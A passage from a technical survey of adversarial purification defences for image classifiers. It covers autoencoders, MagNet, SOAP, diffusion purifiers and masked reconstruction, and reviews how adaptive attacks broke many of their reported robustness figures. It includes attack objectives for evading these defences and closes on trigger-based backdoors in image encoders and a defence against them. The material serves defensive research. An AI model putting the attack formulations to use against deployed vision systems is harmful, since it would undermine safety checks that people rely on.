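They suggest that an autoencoder has more blind spots because it is trained without regard to the classifier's task. The autoencoder must have either enlarged some perturbations or moved clean digits closer to the point where the classifier changes its answer. The ideal denoiser for normally distributed data would shrink every perturbation, so either these autoencoders were far from ideal or the digits form separate clusters, as in the example with two values, and both seem likely.

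Gu and Rigazio concluded that the whole system needs to be trained together. They proposed a classifier with a penalty on how strongly each layer responds to the previous one. The penalty modestly increased the distortion needed to fool the classifier, by 8% to 27%.

### MagNet: rejecting some inputs and rebuilding the rest

Meng and Chen (2017), in *MagNet*, returned to autoencoders with a system that can also refuse to classify an image. They reasoned that an autoencoder can move an input back to the set of natural images only if the input is still close to that set. Detectors therefore reject inputs that seem too far away. An autoencoder called the reformer reconstructs the rest and passes them to the classifier, which is unchanged.

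One type of detector measures the reconstruction error, $\|x - r(x)\|$. An autoencoder trained on natural images should reproduce such images well and unfamiliar inputs badly, so a large error suggests an attack. Meng and Chen set the threshold using clean images, and for digits they allowed each detector to wrongly reject at most 0.1% of them.

Small perturbations barely change the reconstruction error, so the CIFAR-10 defense also uses detectors that compare the classifier's outputs for $x$ and its reconstruction $r(x)$. If reconstructing an image changes the predicted probabilities a lot, the original prediction probably depended on something the autoencoder removed. These detectors also divide the classifier's scores by a constant, 10 or 40, before turning them into probabilities. Without this step, a very confident classifier would give almost 100% to the same class for both inputs,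 which would hide the difference between them.

On clean images, MagNet lowered accuracy from 99.4% to 99.1% on digits and from 90.6% to 86.8% on CIFAR-10. Under ten attacks that targeted only the classifier, its accuracy on digits was at least 99% in all but one case, which was 92.0%. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 ranged from 76.3% to 100.0%.

These scores count an attacked image as correct if MagNet either rejects it or labels it correctly. That explains why MagNet could score 100.0% on CIFAR-10 images attacked with FGSM and only 86.8% on clean ones. It also explains why some larger perturbations gave higher scores, since they are easier to detect. Rejection may be good enough for a system that can pass the image to a person, but the figures aren't comparable with the robust accuracies of purifiers that can't reject images.

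The CIFAR-10 autoencoder was also a very weak purifier by the standards of the Gaussian example. It had three small convolutional layers and no bottleneck, and Meng and Chen trained it with noise of standard deviation 0.025. If the Gaussian formula applied, a perturbation would keep half its size in directions where images vary by 0.025, and 94% of its size in directions where they vary by 0.1.

### Choosing an autoencoder at random

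Meng and Chen acknowledged that MagNet fails against a white-box attack. When they computed Carlini and Wagner's attack through the reformer, it succeeded every time. They thought no defence was likely to survive such an attacker, and aimed instead to stop one who knows everything about the defence except its trained weights. They call this a gray-box attack.

Their method was to train eight autoencoders and pick one at random for each input. To make the eight differ, they used the loss

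$$\sum_{i=1}^{8} \mathrm{MSE}\big(x, r_i(x)\big) - \alpha \sum_{i=1}^{8} \mathrm{MSE}\big(r_i(x), \bar r(x)\big)$$

where MSE is the mean squared error, $\bar r(x)$ is the average of the eight outputs, and $\alpha$ was 0.2. The second term rewards each autoencoder for departing from the average.

Meng and Chen tested random selection among eight autoencoders on CIFAR-10, without MagNet's detectors. Perturbations computed through one autoencoder reduced accuracy to about 0% when MagNet used the same one, but accuracy was above 90% when it used any of the others. When MagNet chose at random, accuracy was 80.3% to 81.7%. This is almost exactly the expected result, because MagNet picks one of the other seven autoencoders seven times out of eight, and seven eighths of 92.5% is about 81%. The score therefore depends on the attacker preparing for only one autoencoder. Meng and Chen did not test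 an attack aimed at all eight.

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, ran that kind of attack a few months later. They kept to the gray-box rules and never used the defender's weights. Instead, they trained 32 autoencoders of their own and looked for perturbations that worked against all of them:

$$\min_{x'} \; \|x'-x\|_2^2 + c\sum_j \ell\big(r_j(x')\big) + d\sum_j \max\big(D_j(x') - \tau_j,\, 0\big)$$

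The first term keeps the perturbation small. In the second term, the loss $\ell$ stays high until the classifier gives the attacker's chosen label to the image reconstructed by autoencoder $r_j$. The third term penalizes scores from detector $D_j$ above its threshold $\tau_j$. Carlini and Wagner made their own detectors stricter than the defender's, so that an image that passed them would probably pass the defender's too.

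| Data | System | Success rate | Mean $\ell_2$ size of perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | no defence | 100% | 1.64 |
| Digits | MagNet | 99% | 2.25 |
| CIFAR-10 | no defence | 100% | 0.30 |
| CIFAR-10 | MagNet | 100% | 0.45 |

These attacks had to produce a particular wrong label, which is harder than producing any wrong label. The attacker needed perturbations 37% to 50% larger with MagNet in place, but the CIFAR-10 perturbations were less than half the $\ell_2$ budget of 1 that Hoang and colleagues used. Carlini and Wagner had to build the CIFAR-10 version from the paper's description because the published code didn't include it, but Sun and colleagues' BPDA result for MagNet also suggests that the weakness was real.

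*On The Utility of Conditional Generation Based Mutual Information* (2018) reports that MagNet was less effective against attacks that keep the $\ell_1$ size of the perturbation small, even when the attacker targeted only the classifier and did not know about MagNet.

Carlini and Wagner also tested APE-GAN, a purifier with a similar design that was trained as a generative adversarial network, in which a second network is trained to distinguish the purifier's output from real images. An ordinary attack on APE-GAN and the classifier together always succeeded. The attacked digits were at a mean distance of 4.3 from the originals. Purifying them increased this distance to 5.8, making faint lines in the attacked images more pronounced.

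### Training on the classifier's features

Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017) applied the idea to full-size ImageNet photographs in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*. An autoencoder with a bottleneck blurred the photographs so much that accuracy on clean images fell from 76.7% to 58.3%. Liao and colleagues therefore used a U-net, which adds direct connections from encoder layers to the matching decoder layers so that fine detail can bypass the bottleneck. Their U-net also estimates the perturbation and subtracts it, which is easier than reconstructing the whole image. With the U-net, accuracy on clean images was 75.3%.

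Both networks were trained on attacked images to minimise the pixel difference from the originals. The U-net was far better at this, yet it gave almost no protection. Under classifier-only attacks with a budget of 16/255, it reduced the average pixel error from 0.0437 to 0.0164, but classifier accuracy fell from 14.4% to 13.8%. With the blurry autoencoder, the error was 0.0360 and accuracy was 36.7%.

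To find out why, Liao and colleagues followed 30 attacked images through the classifier. At each layer, they measured how far the activations were from those of the clean image, relative to the size of the clean activations. The perturbation left after cleaning was small in the pixels but grew from layer to layer. At the top layer, it was nearly as large as the perturbation from the uncleaned attack and much larger than the one from random noise.

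This growth, which they call error amplification, happens because an attacker's changes add up, whereas random changes would cancel. A purifier that subtracts a fraction of every pixel's perturbation leaves a weaker version of the same pattern, and the remaining changes still add up. If each layer increased the relative error by 20%, twenty layers would increase it 38-fold.

Liao and colleagues therefore changed the loss. They passed the clean image $x$ and the cleaned image $\hat x$ through the fixed classifier and minimised

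$$\|f_l(\hat x) - f_l(x)\|_1$$

where $f_l$ is the output of layer $l$. One version uses the last convolutional layer and another uses the logits, the scores from which the classifier computes its probabilities. Neither needs labels. The table compares these versions with the two networks trained on pixels, all at a budget of 16/255.

| What the loss compares | Clean | Classifier-only attack | Transfer attack |
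|---|---|---|---|
| No purifier | 76.7% | 14.4% | 41.0% |
| Pixels, bottleneck | 58.3% | 36.7% | 48.8% |
| Pixels, U-net | 75.3% | 13.8% | 55.7% |
| Features, U-net | 76.1% | 67.4% | 71.8% |
| Logits, U-net | 76.2% | 69.2% | 72.2% |

The cleaned images were farther from the originals in pixels than the attacked ones were. The denoiser removes some of the perturbation but also adds a pattern that pushes the classifier back towards the right answer. This helped other classifiers too. A denoiser trained with one classifier gave a second classifier 71.7% accuracy at 16/255, compared with 72.9% for a denoiser trained for the second classifier.

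A version of the method won the defence track of a 2017 competition at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, ahead of 106 other teams. Other competitors submitted the attack programs without having seen the defences they had to beat.

Liao and colleagues describe their main test as white-box, but they concede in a footnote that the attacker doesn't know about the denoiser. In *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, Athalye and Carlini (2018) tested an attacker who knows about it. The denoiser is an ordinary network that has no randomness and doesn't mask gradients, so they ran standard PGD on the denoiser and classifier together. With a perturbation budget of only 4/255, the attack reduced accuracy to 0% and could make the system give any chosen label for every image.

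Athalye and Carlini point out that Carlini and Wagner defined the unaware attacker only to show that some defences failed even against an attacker this weak.

### Training the autoencoder against attacks on the whole system

The denoiser's training set had a fixed stock of attacks, all computed without the denoiser. Li, Tian and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Adversarial Perturbation with Adversarially Trained Auto-encoders*, instead computed new attacks throughout training, each one through the current autoencoder and the classifier. The classifier's weights $\theta$ stayed fixed, and only the autoencoder's weights $\phi$ changed:

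$$\min_\phi \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|e\|\le\epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(r_\phi(x+e)), y\big) + \lambda\, d\big(r_\phi(x), x\big)\Big]$$

Here $f_\theta$ is again the classifier, and $d$ measures the difference between two images. The first term is Mądry and colleagues' objective for adversarial training, applied to a longer network whose last layers are frozen. The second term keeps clean images recognisable. Li and colleagues used this term for CIFAR-10 but set $\lambda$ to zero for digits, where they found it unnecessary.

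The table gives their white-box results on 1,000 images per attack. They also trained a version of Liao and colleagues' denoiser for comparison. The FGSM budget was 0.3 on digits and 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

| Data | Defence | Clean | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | none | 99.6% | 41.1% | 1.6% |
| Digits | Liao and colleagues' denoiser | 98.3% | 57.1% | 1.3% |
| Digits | adversarially trained autoencoder | 99.1% | 96.9% | 94.8% |
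| Digits | adversarially trained classifier | 99.5% | 98.0% | 97.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | none | 89.2% | 22.6% | 10.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Liao and colleagues' denoiser | 83.3% | 18.1% | 9.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | adversarially trained autoencoder | 63.5% | 50.8% | 43.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | adversarially trained classifier | 71.1% | 52.1% | 48.2% |

This is a real improvement on the earlier autoencoders, since the attacks had full access to both networks. But the PGD attack on CIFAR-10 used only ten steps and the same settings as in training, so a stronger attack would probably lower the 43.6% accuracy. Attacks on the classifier alone left CIFAR-10 accuracy at about 63%, roughly the same as on clean images and about 20 points higher than under white-box PGD.

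The autoencoder did slightly worse than adversarial training of the classifier and reduced clean accuracy more, by 26 points compared with 18. It also loses most of the advantages of a purifier, because training it requires labels and a constant supply of new attacks. Its protection may also be limited to the kind of perturbation used in training. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner's $\ell_2$ attack reduced accuracy to 0.2%, although Li and colleagues list no limit on the size of these perturbations, and an attack without a limit should always succeed eventually.

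The remaining advantage is that one autoencoder can protect several classifiers. On digits, Li and colleagues moved an autoencoder trained with one convolutional network to three others, and attacked each new combination directly. Accuracy under PGD was 88.2% to 90.9%. With a network that had no convolutional layers, accuracy was only 71.8% under PGD and 79.7% on clean inputs. Training the autoencoder with three classifiers at once raised these to 85.4% under PGD and 95.0% on clean inputs. Li and colleagues left CIFAR-10 for future work.

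It isn't clear how much of this counts as cleaning. With $\lambda = 0$, the objective doesn't require the output to resemble the input. The autoencoder could itself recognise the digit and output a typical example of it, which would also explain why its output works with other classifiers. In that case, the purifier would do most of the robust classification.

### Current use

Researchers still use autoencoders trained without such attacks, and accuracy is still much lower when the attacker knows about the autoencoder. *Towards Adversarial Purification using Denoising AutoEncoders* (Kalaria, Hazra and Chakrabarti, 2022) mainly proposes an iterative method but also tests a single pass for comparison. On CIFAR-10, the single pass lowered clean accuracy from 95.4% to 79.0%. Accuracy was 36.7% under an attack on the classifier alone and 19.9% when the attack included the autoencoder. On ImageNet,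 top-10 accuracy was 89.9% under the stronger classifier-only attack and 13.4% under the attack that included the autoencoder.

Recent papers apply autoencoders to more specialised tasks. *Autoencoder-based Denoising Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection* (2025) uses a denoising autoencoder to protect systems that locate objects in a scene, and *TopoReformer* (2025) uses an autoencoder to protect text recognition. *TopoReformer* notes that autoencoder purifiers often reduce accuracy on clean inputs, and tries to avoid this by preserving the overall shape of the set of natural images.

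Khatun and Usman (2025), in *Classical Autoencoder Distillation of Quantum Adversarial Manipulations*, used an ordinary autoencoder to protect a quantum classifier, a model that processes an image with a sequence of adjustable operations on quantum bits. They simulated a classifier with ten quantum bits and 100 layers of operations. PGD with a budget of 0.3 reduced its accuracy to almost 0%, from 85% on digits and 70% on small pictures of clothing. Cleaning the attacked images with the autoencoder raised accuracy to 80% on digits and 65% on clothing.

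Khatun and Usman call this a white-box test, but their attacker knows only the classifier. They computed the perturbations on the quantum classifier alone, then passed the attacked images through an autoencoder trained on pairs of attacked and clean images. Gu and Rigazio ran a similar test on digits with a classical classifier in 2014, before attacking the autoencoder and classifier together. A joint attack should also be possible here, because the existing attack already uses the simulated quantum classifier's gradient and the autoencoder is differentiable.

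*Defending Quantum Classifiers against Adversarial Perturbations through Quantum Autoencoders* (2026) removes the need to train on attacked images. It uses a quantum autoencoder and also measures how faithfully the encoder has preserved each input.

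## Purifiers that search or sample at test time

A single pass through an autoencoder replaces the image with the network's output, which usually loses some detail. A purifier can instead use the network only to measure how plausible an image is, then change the image in small steps to make it more plausible. Kalaria and colleagues tried the same denoising autoencoder both ways on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy was 79.0% with a single pass and about 91% with their best search.

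The search takes longer than a single pass, and its gradient is harder to compute. As a result, several robust accuracies reported for these purifiers turned out to be far too high.

### Searching among a generator's images

Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa introduced Defense-GAN in 2018. It uses the generator $G$ of a generative adversarial network, which turns a short list of random numbers $z$, called a latent vector, into an image. For each input $x$, Defense-GAN looks for the latent vector whose image is nearest to $x$:

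$$z^* = \arg\min_z \|G(z) - x\|_2^2$$

It runs gradient descent from several random starting points and passes the best match, $G(z^*)$, to the classifier. The classifier therefore receives only images the generator can produce.

The generator must be able to produce a close match for every clean image, and the search must find it. Handwritten digits are simple enough for this. In a comparison by Shi and colleagues, Defense-GAN had 95.92% accuracy on clean digits and 91.93% under PGD with a budget of 0.3. Without a defence, the same classifier had 99.15% accuracy on clean digits and 0.00% under the attack. Shi and colleagues left Defense-GAN out of their CIFAR-10 comparison because it doesn't work on that dataset.

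PuVAE (Hwang et al., 2019) replaces the search with a short list of candidates, one reconstruction of the image for each class. It produces them with a variational autoencoder, a kind of autoencoder that can also generate new images. The autoencoder takes the class label as an extra input. PuVAE then gives the classifier the reconstruction closest to the input image. This is much faster than a search, but choosing the closest candidate is already a kind of classification, so an attacker who makes a wrong class's reconstruction the closest has probably succeeded before the classifier runs.

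Athalye and colleagues used BPDA to reduce the accuracy of Defense-GAN, a defence for handwritten digits, to 55%. They also found misclassified images that looked like the original digit and that the generator could produce. A perfect search would return such an image unchanged, so some of the remaining accuracy seems to come from errors in the search.

### SOAP: running an attack in reverse

Self-supervised Online Adversarial Purification (SOAP), the method of Shi and colleagues, searches over images instead of latent vectors. During training, a network learns to classify images and to do a second task that needs no labels. Both tasks share the network's early layers. An attack that disturbs those layers should also make the second task harder, so SOAP changes the image until the network does better on it:

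$$\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}\big(\delta - \gamma\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L_{\mathrm{aux}}(x+\delta)),\, -\epsilon_p,\, \epsilon_p\big)$$

Here $\delta$ is the correction, $L_{\mathrm{aux}}$ is the loss on the second task, $\gamma$ is the step size and $\epsilon_p$ is the largest correction allowed for any pixel value. This is PGD with the sign reversed and a loss that doesn't depend on the label. SOAP starts with $\delta$ at zero and takes five steps.

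Shi and colleagues tried three tasks:

- reconstructing the image
- predicting how far someone has rotated it
- giving the same class scores to the image and to a flipped and cropped copy, which they call label consistency

The attacker's budget is unknown at test time, so SOAP tries several values of its own perturbation budget $\epsilon_p$ for each image and keeps the smallest one that minimises the loss. In the paper's tests, the average loss stopped falling when $\epsilon_p$ was slightly above the attacker's true budget.

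With reconstruction as the second task, a convolutional network reached 84.92% accuracy on digits under PGD with a budget of 0.3, compared with 27.54% for the same network without the search. On CIFAR-10, SOAP with label consistency had 84.07% clean accuracy and 51.42% under PGD at 8/255, compared with 74.23% clean and 42.11% under PGD for the adversarially trained network.

Shi and colleagues avoided reconstruction on CIFAR-10 because autoencoders have trouble with realistic images. Ma, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Rectifying Adversarial Sample with Low Entropy Prior for Test-Time Defense*, tested it there and found only 17.29% accuracy under PGD, with 78.10% on clean images. They also proposed an addition to SOAP, having observed that classifiers often mislabel attacked images with high confidence. Each round makes the classifier first less certain and then more certain, while lowering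 the reconstruction error throughout. This raised accuracy under PGD to 31.52% but lowered clean accuracy to 67.77%.

The attacks in SOAP's main results ignored the search. Shi and colleagues also tried an attack that maximised

$$L_{\mathrm{cls}}(x) - \beta L_{\mathrm{aux}}(x)$$

where $L_{\mathrm{cls}}$ is the classification loss and $\beta$ sets the weight of the second task. With a positive $\beta$, the attack looks for images that fool the classifier but have a low $L_{\mathrm{aux}}$, so that SOAP has little to correct. This didn't help the attacker, and with two of the three tasks SOAP's accuracy rose as $\beta$ increased. However, the attack still computed the classifier's loss on the image before purification, so it didn't look for changes that would survive the search.

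Croce and colleagues attacked the label-consistency version of SOAP by running its search, computing the classifier's gradient at each intermediate image and averaging the results. This pushed the whole sequence of images towards a wrong label, and accuracy was 3.7% after 1,000 attack steps. The original results already contained a warning sign, since 20 steps of PGD had done no more damage than a single step of FGSM (51.42% accuracy compared with 51.02%). SOAP also took 518 times as long as the classifier alone.

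### APuDAE: lowering the reconstruction error

APuDAE, the method of Kalaria and colleagues, applies the search to a separate denoising autoencoder $r$. They expected attacked images to have a higher reconstruction error than clean ones, because the autoencoder removes part of the perturbation and so returns something different from its input. The simplest version of APuDAE repeats

$$x_{i+1} = x_i - \alpha \nabla_x \|x_i - r(x_i)\|_2^2$$

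for a fixed number of steps and gives the final $x_i$, not $r(x_i)$, to the classifier.

The example of normally distributed data from the last section shows why the search keeps more detail. With noise of standard deviation 0.5, the ideal autoencoder keeps 80% of the variation in a direction where images vary a lot and about 4% in a direction where they vary little. If the autoencoder keeps a fraction $j$ in some direction, one step of the search keeps $1 - 2\alpha(1-j)^2$. Fifteen steps with $\alpha = 0.1$ therefore keep 89% in the first direction and 5% in the second. The search removes almost as much noise as the single pass and damages the image less, but it also keeps more of any perturbation that resembles real variation between images.

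Taking more steps still lowers clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, going from 12 to 18 steps lowered it from 87.9% to 84.3%, while raising accuracy on attacked images from 63.2% to 70.2%. The attack was BIM with a budget of 8/255, aimed only at the classifier.

Kalaria and colleagues improved on this by changing the loss to

$$\frac{\max\big(\|x - r(x)\|_2^2 - \mu,\; 0\big)}{s}$$

where $\mu$ and $s$ describe the average and spread of the reconstruction error on clean training images. Once an image's error is below average, the loss is zero and the search has no reason to change it further. Clean accuracy rose to 90.7%, with the same 70.2% on attacked images. Adding a little random noise at each step gave 90.8% and 72.9%. On digits, the simple version had 97.3% clean accuracy and 95.1% under PGD with a budget of 0.1.

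### Whether a search resists white-box attacks

Kalaria and colleagues argue that nobody can attack APuDAE directly because the search is not differentiable. This is wrong for the search they describe. Each step only subtracts a gradient, and that gradient has a derivative of its own. If $J$ is the Jacobian of the autoencoder and doesn't change near the current image, the derivative of one step is

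$$I - 2\alpha (I - J)^\top (I - J)$$

An autoencoder built from standard layers is smooth almost everywhere, so the attacker can multiply these factors together by the chain rule. When $J$ changes, the formula gains another term, which ordinary machine-learning software can also compute. The main obstacle is memory, which Du and colleagues deal with by recomputing each step during the backward pass.

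A similar argument was made for another defence, which adjusts the activations inside a classifier until a simple encoder and decoder can reconstruct them well. The gradient of this optimisation was expected to be too difficult to calculate. Croce and colleagues rebuilt the defence and measured 34.5% accuracy at a budget of 2/255 against a 20-step attack that ignored the defence. With an approximate gradient, the same attack reduced accuracy to 9.5%, and a stronger one reduced it to 5.6%.

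Kalaria and colleagues themselves tested APuDAE against two adaptive attacks. The first replaced the search with a single pass through the autoencoder when computing the gradient, and reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 68.0%. The second attacked the classifier while trying to keep the reconstruction error low, and reduced accuracy to 50.7% on CIFAR-10 and top-10 accuracy to 40.7% on ImageNet. An attacker therefore gains a lot from knowing about the purifier. Neither attack computed a gradient through the search, so APuDAE's true accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 is probably below 50.7%. SOAP had a similar accuracy before Croce and colleagues lowered it by attacking the images that its search produced.

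### PurSAMERE: a search without secret randomness

PurSAMERE, the February 2026 method of Hoang and colleagues, also lowers a reconstruction error, but it adds noise to the image first and averages over several noisy copies:

$$R(x;\sigma) = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}_n \|x - r_\sigma(x + \sigma n)\|_2^2, \qquad n \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

Here $r_\sigma$ is a denoiser for noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. When the noise is small,

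$$R(x;\sigma) \approx d + \sigma^2\Big(\|\nabla \log p(x)\|_2^2 + 2\,\mathrm{tr}\,\nabla^2 \log p(x)\Big)$$

where $d$ is the number of pixel values and $p$ is the probability density of natural images. The squared gradient is zero at the top of a peak in $\log p$, but also at the bottom of a valley. The last term adds up the curvature in every direction and is negative at a peak and positive in a valley, so minimising $R$ favours peaks. Peaks are useful because a clean image and its attacked copy may both climb to the same one, which would give the classifier the same input.

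Because the denoiser is only a trained approximation, $R$ can have narrow dips that don't correspond to real peaks. PurSAMERE tries to avoid them with a two-part step:

$$x^{+} = x_{k-1} + \rho\, \frac{\nabla R(x_{k-1};\sigma_k)}{\|\nabla R(x_{k-1};\sigma_k)\|_2}, \qquad x_k = \Pi\big(x_{k-1} - \eta_k \nabla R(x^{+};\sigma_k)\big)$$

The first part moves a distance $\rho$ uphill to find a worse image nearby. The second uses the gradient there to move downhill from the original position. If that position is in a narrow dip, the uphill move lands outside it, where the gradient is less likely to lead back in. $\Pi$ keeps the pixel values in range and the image within a set $\ell_2$ distance of the input. In practice, Hoang and colleagues use the Adam optimiser to adjust the size of each downhill step.

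They ran 232 of these steps on each CIFAR-10 image, with the noise level falling from 50 to 0.01. Each step needs two gradients, each averaged over four noisy copies, so cleaning one image takes 1,856 forward and backward passes through the denoiser.

PurSAMERE fixes its random numbers in advance, so the same input always gives the same output and its robustness doesn't depend on secret noise. Hoang and colleagues justify this design by citing tests of random purifiers, in which two diffusion purifiers had only 16.8% and 4.98% accuracy at 8/255 when the attacker knew the noise.

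In its longest test, with 200 attack steps on 1,000 images, PurSAMERE had 84.6% clean accuracy. Its robust accuracy was 67.9% against $\ell_\infty$ attacks, 66.9% against $\ell_1$ and 63.9% against $\ell_2$, at the budgets given in the first section. The attacker knew the purifier and its random numbers.

But determinism removes only one source of gradient masking. The attack still treated the purifier as the identity function when computing gradients, which works well only if the purifier hardly changes the image. In this test, PurSAMERE could move an image by an $\ell_2$ distance of 3, whereas changing every value by 8/255 moves it by only 1.7.

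The comparison with other methods also seems uneven. Hoang and colleagues list DiffPure at 42.2% under BPDA with EOT. *AMRM-Pure* lists the same figure for an attack with exact gradients, and reports 78.53% for DiffPure under BPDA. If *AMRM-Pure* is right, DiffPure did better than PurSAMERE when both faced approximate gradients, although the attacker still didn't know DiffPure's noise. An attack with exact gradients would give a much better idea of how robust PurSAMERE is.

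### Diffusion: adding noise and removing it gradually

DiffPure, which Nie and colleagues published in 2022, samples a new image instead of minimising an error. It first mixes the input with random noise:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\, x + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\; n, \qquad n \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

The number $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from 1 towards 0 as $t$ grows, so a larger $t$ means more noise and less image. A diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise at every level, then produces a clean image in many small steps, each much like a pass through a denoising autoencoder.

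The added noise is meant to mask the perturbation. With enough noise, a clean image and its attacked copy become almost indistinguishable, but so do different images. Huang and colleagues point out that the noise needed to mask the perturbation completely also destroys much of the image's content.

The first tests of such purifiers can be misleading, as they were for an earlier method called Adaptive Denoising Purification. It adds noise, takes ten denoising steps, repeats this process ten times and averages the classifier's predictions. Its inventors measured 69.71% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 against an attack that used the identity function for the purifier's backward pass. Croce and colleagues noticed that this approximation was unnecessary, since the purifier consists only of ordinary passes through a network. With the actual gradient, averaged over 200 noise draws, they measured 33.7%.

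DiffPure's accuracy fell in the same way, from 70.64% in the original paper to about 42%. Lee and Kim's *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* recommended PGD with EOT for these purifiers in 2023, and later evaluations combined it with exact gradients. Hoang and colleagues also cite a diffusion-based purifier for the 16.8% figure, where the attacker knows the noise.

### Masked reconstruction

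A masked autoencoder divides an image into square patches, hides some of them and learns to predict the hidden ones from the rest. It computes attention weights, which determine how much each visible patch contributes to the prediction. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) builds a purifier on the finding that perturbations disturb these weights.

The paper illustrates the effect with a photograph of tape in which a hidden patch contains one of the holes. For the clean image, the network relied mainly on the area around the patch and on a similar hole. For the attacked image, it gave high weights to distant patches with quite different colours and shapes.

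Ideally, the purifier would restore the attention weights of the clean image, but it doesn't have the clean image. AMRM-Pure therefore lowers the reconstruction error of the hidden patches, $L_{\mathrm{rec}}$:

$$x^{s} = \mathrm{clip}\big(x^{s-1} - \lambda\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L_{\mathrm{rec}}(x^{s-1})),\, \eta\big)$$

Here $\lambda$ is the step size and $\eta$ limits the total correction. SOAP uses the same kind of update. The paper treats lowering this error as equivalent to restoring the weights, but its theorem only proves a lower bound on the reconstruction error. The bound rises with the change in attention, minus a constant that could make it loose. In experiments on 100 attacked images per dataset, the reconstruction error and the change in attention did fall together during purification.

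The method has two versions, one using an ordinary masked autoencoder and the other using MaskDiT, a diffusion model trained on partly hidden images. The researchers also fine-tuned both with a classification loss, so the fine-tuned variants need labels and a particular classifier during training. The table gives accuracy at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. All the attacks used EOT with 20 draws.

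| Purifier | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, BPDA | CIFAR-10, exact gradient | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, exact gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 92.5% | 78.5% | 42.2% | 77.5% | 30.2% |
| Masked autoencoder | 88.6% | 78.9% | 40.5% | 67.5% | 24.8% |
| Masked autoencoder, fine-tuned | 90.1% | 80.2% | 45.2% | 78.9% | 29.5% |
| Masked diffusion | 92.0% | 83.4% | 50.6% | 75.5% | 32.3% |
| Masked diffusion, fine-tuned | 93.1% | 85.4% | 62.1% | 79.5% | 36.9% |

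DiffPure's clean and exact-gradient results on CIFAR-10 are for a larger classifier than the others, so small differences between DiffPure and the other methods don't mean much. The gap between accuracy under BPDA and under exact-gradient attacks is much larger. BPDA overestimated the masked autoencoder's accuracy by 38 points, which would have made it look more robust than the best adversarially trained networks.

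Without fine-tuning, the masked autoencoder was slightly less robust than DiffPure on both datasets. Fine-tuning added about five points, replacing the autoencoder with a diffusion model added eight to ten, and the best results came from doing both. Fine-tuning also makes the purifier partly dependent on the classifier used in training. The fine-tuned diffusion version had 62.1% accuracy with that classifier, 58.4% with a larger one of the same type and 54.2% with a ResNet-50.

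*AMRM-Pure* also claims an advantage over adversarial training. Under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, its fine-tuned diffusion version had 75.83% accuracy and the best adversarially trained network had 63.35%. But AutoAttack often overestimates the robustness of this kind of purifier, and PGD with EOT reduced the same system's accuracy to 62.13%. AutoAttack is a much better test of an ordinary network, so the two approaches look about equally robust here. The purifier's clean accuracy was two points higher, and the adversarially trained network used a million extra training images.

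In Huang and colleagues' comparison, the purifier was also far more accurate than the adversarially trained network against $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ attacks. It kept 65.1% accuracy against $\ell_1$ attacks and 73.6% against $\ell_2$ attacks, although the researchers had fine-tuned it for $\ell_\infty$ attacks.

### Accuracy and cost in recent work

DBLP, a 2025 method by Huang and colleagues, combines an autoencoder with a shortened diffusion process. The encoder compresses the image, the purifier adds noise to the compressed version, and a network removes the noise in one or a few steps. The decoder then produces the purified image. During training, the network also learns to remove perturbations computed against a classifier. An edge map of the input helps the network keep outlines that the shorter process might lose.

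On CIFAR-10, Huang and colleagues report 94.8% accuracy on clean images and 58.4% under $\ell_\infty$ attacks, 16 points more than they list for DiffPure. On ImageNet, they report 78.2% on clean images and 75.6% under PGD at 4/255, far above the figures in *AMRM-Pure*.

The ImageNet results are probably too optimistic. Doubling the budget to 8/255 and the number of PGD steps to 200 lowered accuracy by only 1.4 points, to 74.2%. But a ten-step attack that uses a diffusion model to compute its perturbations reduced accuracy to 63.0% with the same classifier and budget, so the 200-step attack must have missed many perturbations that work.

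The gain in speed is more convincing. Huang and colleagues measured about 53 seconds per image for DiffPure and 0.2 seconds for DBLP. *AMRM-Pure* reports 81.54 seconds for DiffPure on a batch of 32 ImageNet images. If that is the time for the whole batch, DiffPure took about 2.5 seconds per image, so timings from different papers aren't comparable.

In the *AMRM-Pure* tests, the masked autoencoder took 31.51 seconds per ImageNet batch, well under half of DiffPure's time. On CIFAR-10 it was slower, taking 18.25 seconds to DiffPure's 12.39. The fine-tuned diffusion version, which was the most robust, took 62.52 seconds on ImageNet and 29.73 on CIFAR-10. An autoencoder search can therefore be faster than full diffusion on large images, but it no longer has a clear speed advantage now that methods like DBLP need only a few steps.

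### Plausible codes and correct labels

A low reconstruction error doesn't guarantee the right label. The search may move an image away from the attacker's chosen class but end at a plausible image of a third class. This problem is especially clear with backdoors. In *The Platonic Defense*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) try to counter backdoors by purifying the output of an image encoder.

In a backdoor attack, the attacker trains the encoder to work normally until an image contains a trigger, such as a small patch. The encoder then produces a code typical of a class the attacker chose. If a photograph of a dog with the trigger gets the code of a truck, that code may look plausible and contain little information about the dog. Lowering the code's reconstruction error could at best move it away from "truck", without guiding it towards "dog".

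Chen and colleagues get the missing information from other encoders. They pass the same image through several public encoders that they trust, such as CLIP and DINOv2, and train a denoiser that receives those codes as well:

$$\min_D \; \mathbb{E}\,\|D(z + \sigma n,\, z_1, \dots, z_K,\, \sigma) - z\|_2^2$$

Here $z$ is the code from the suspect encoder and $z_1, \dots, z_K$ are the codes from the trusted encoders. The denoiser learns which codes usually occur together, so it can move $z$ towards a code that is consistent with the trusted codes.

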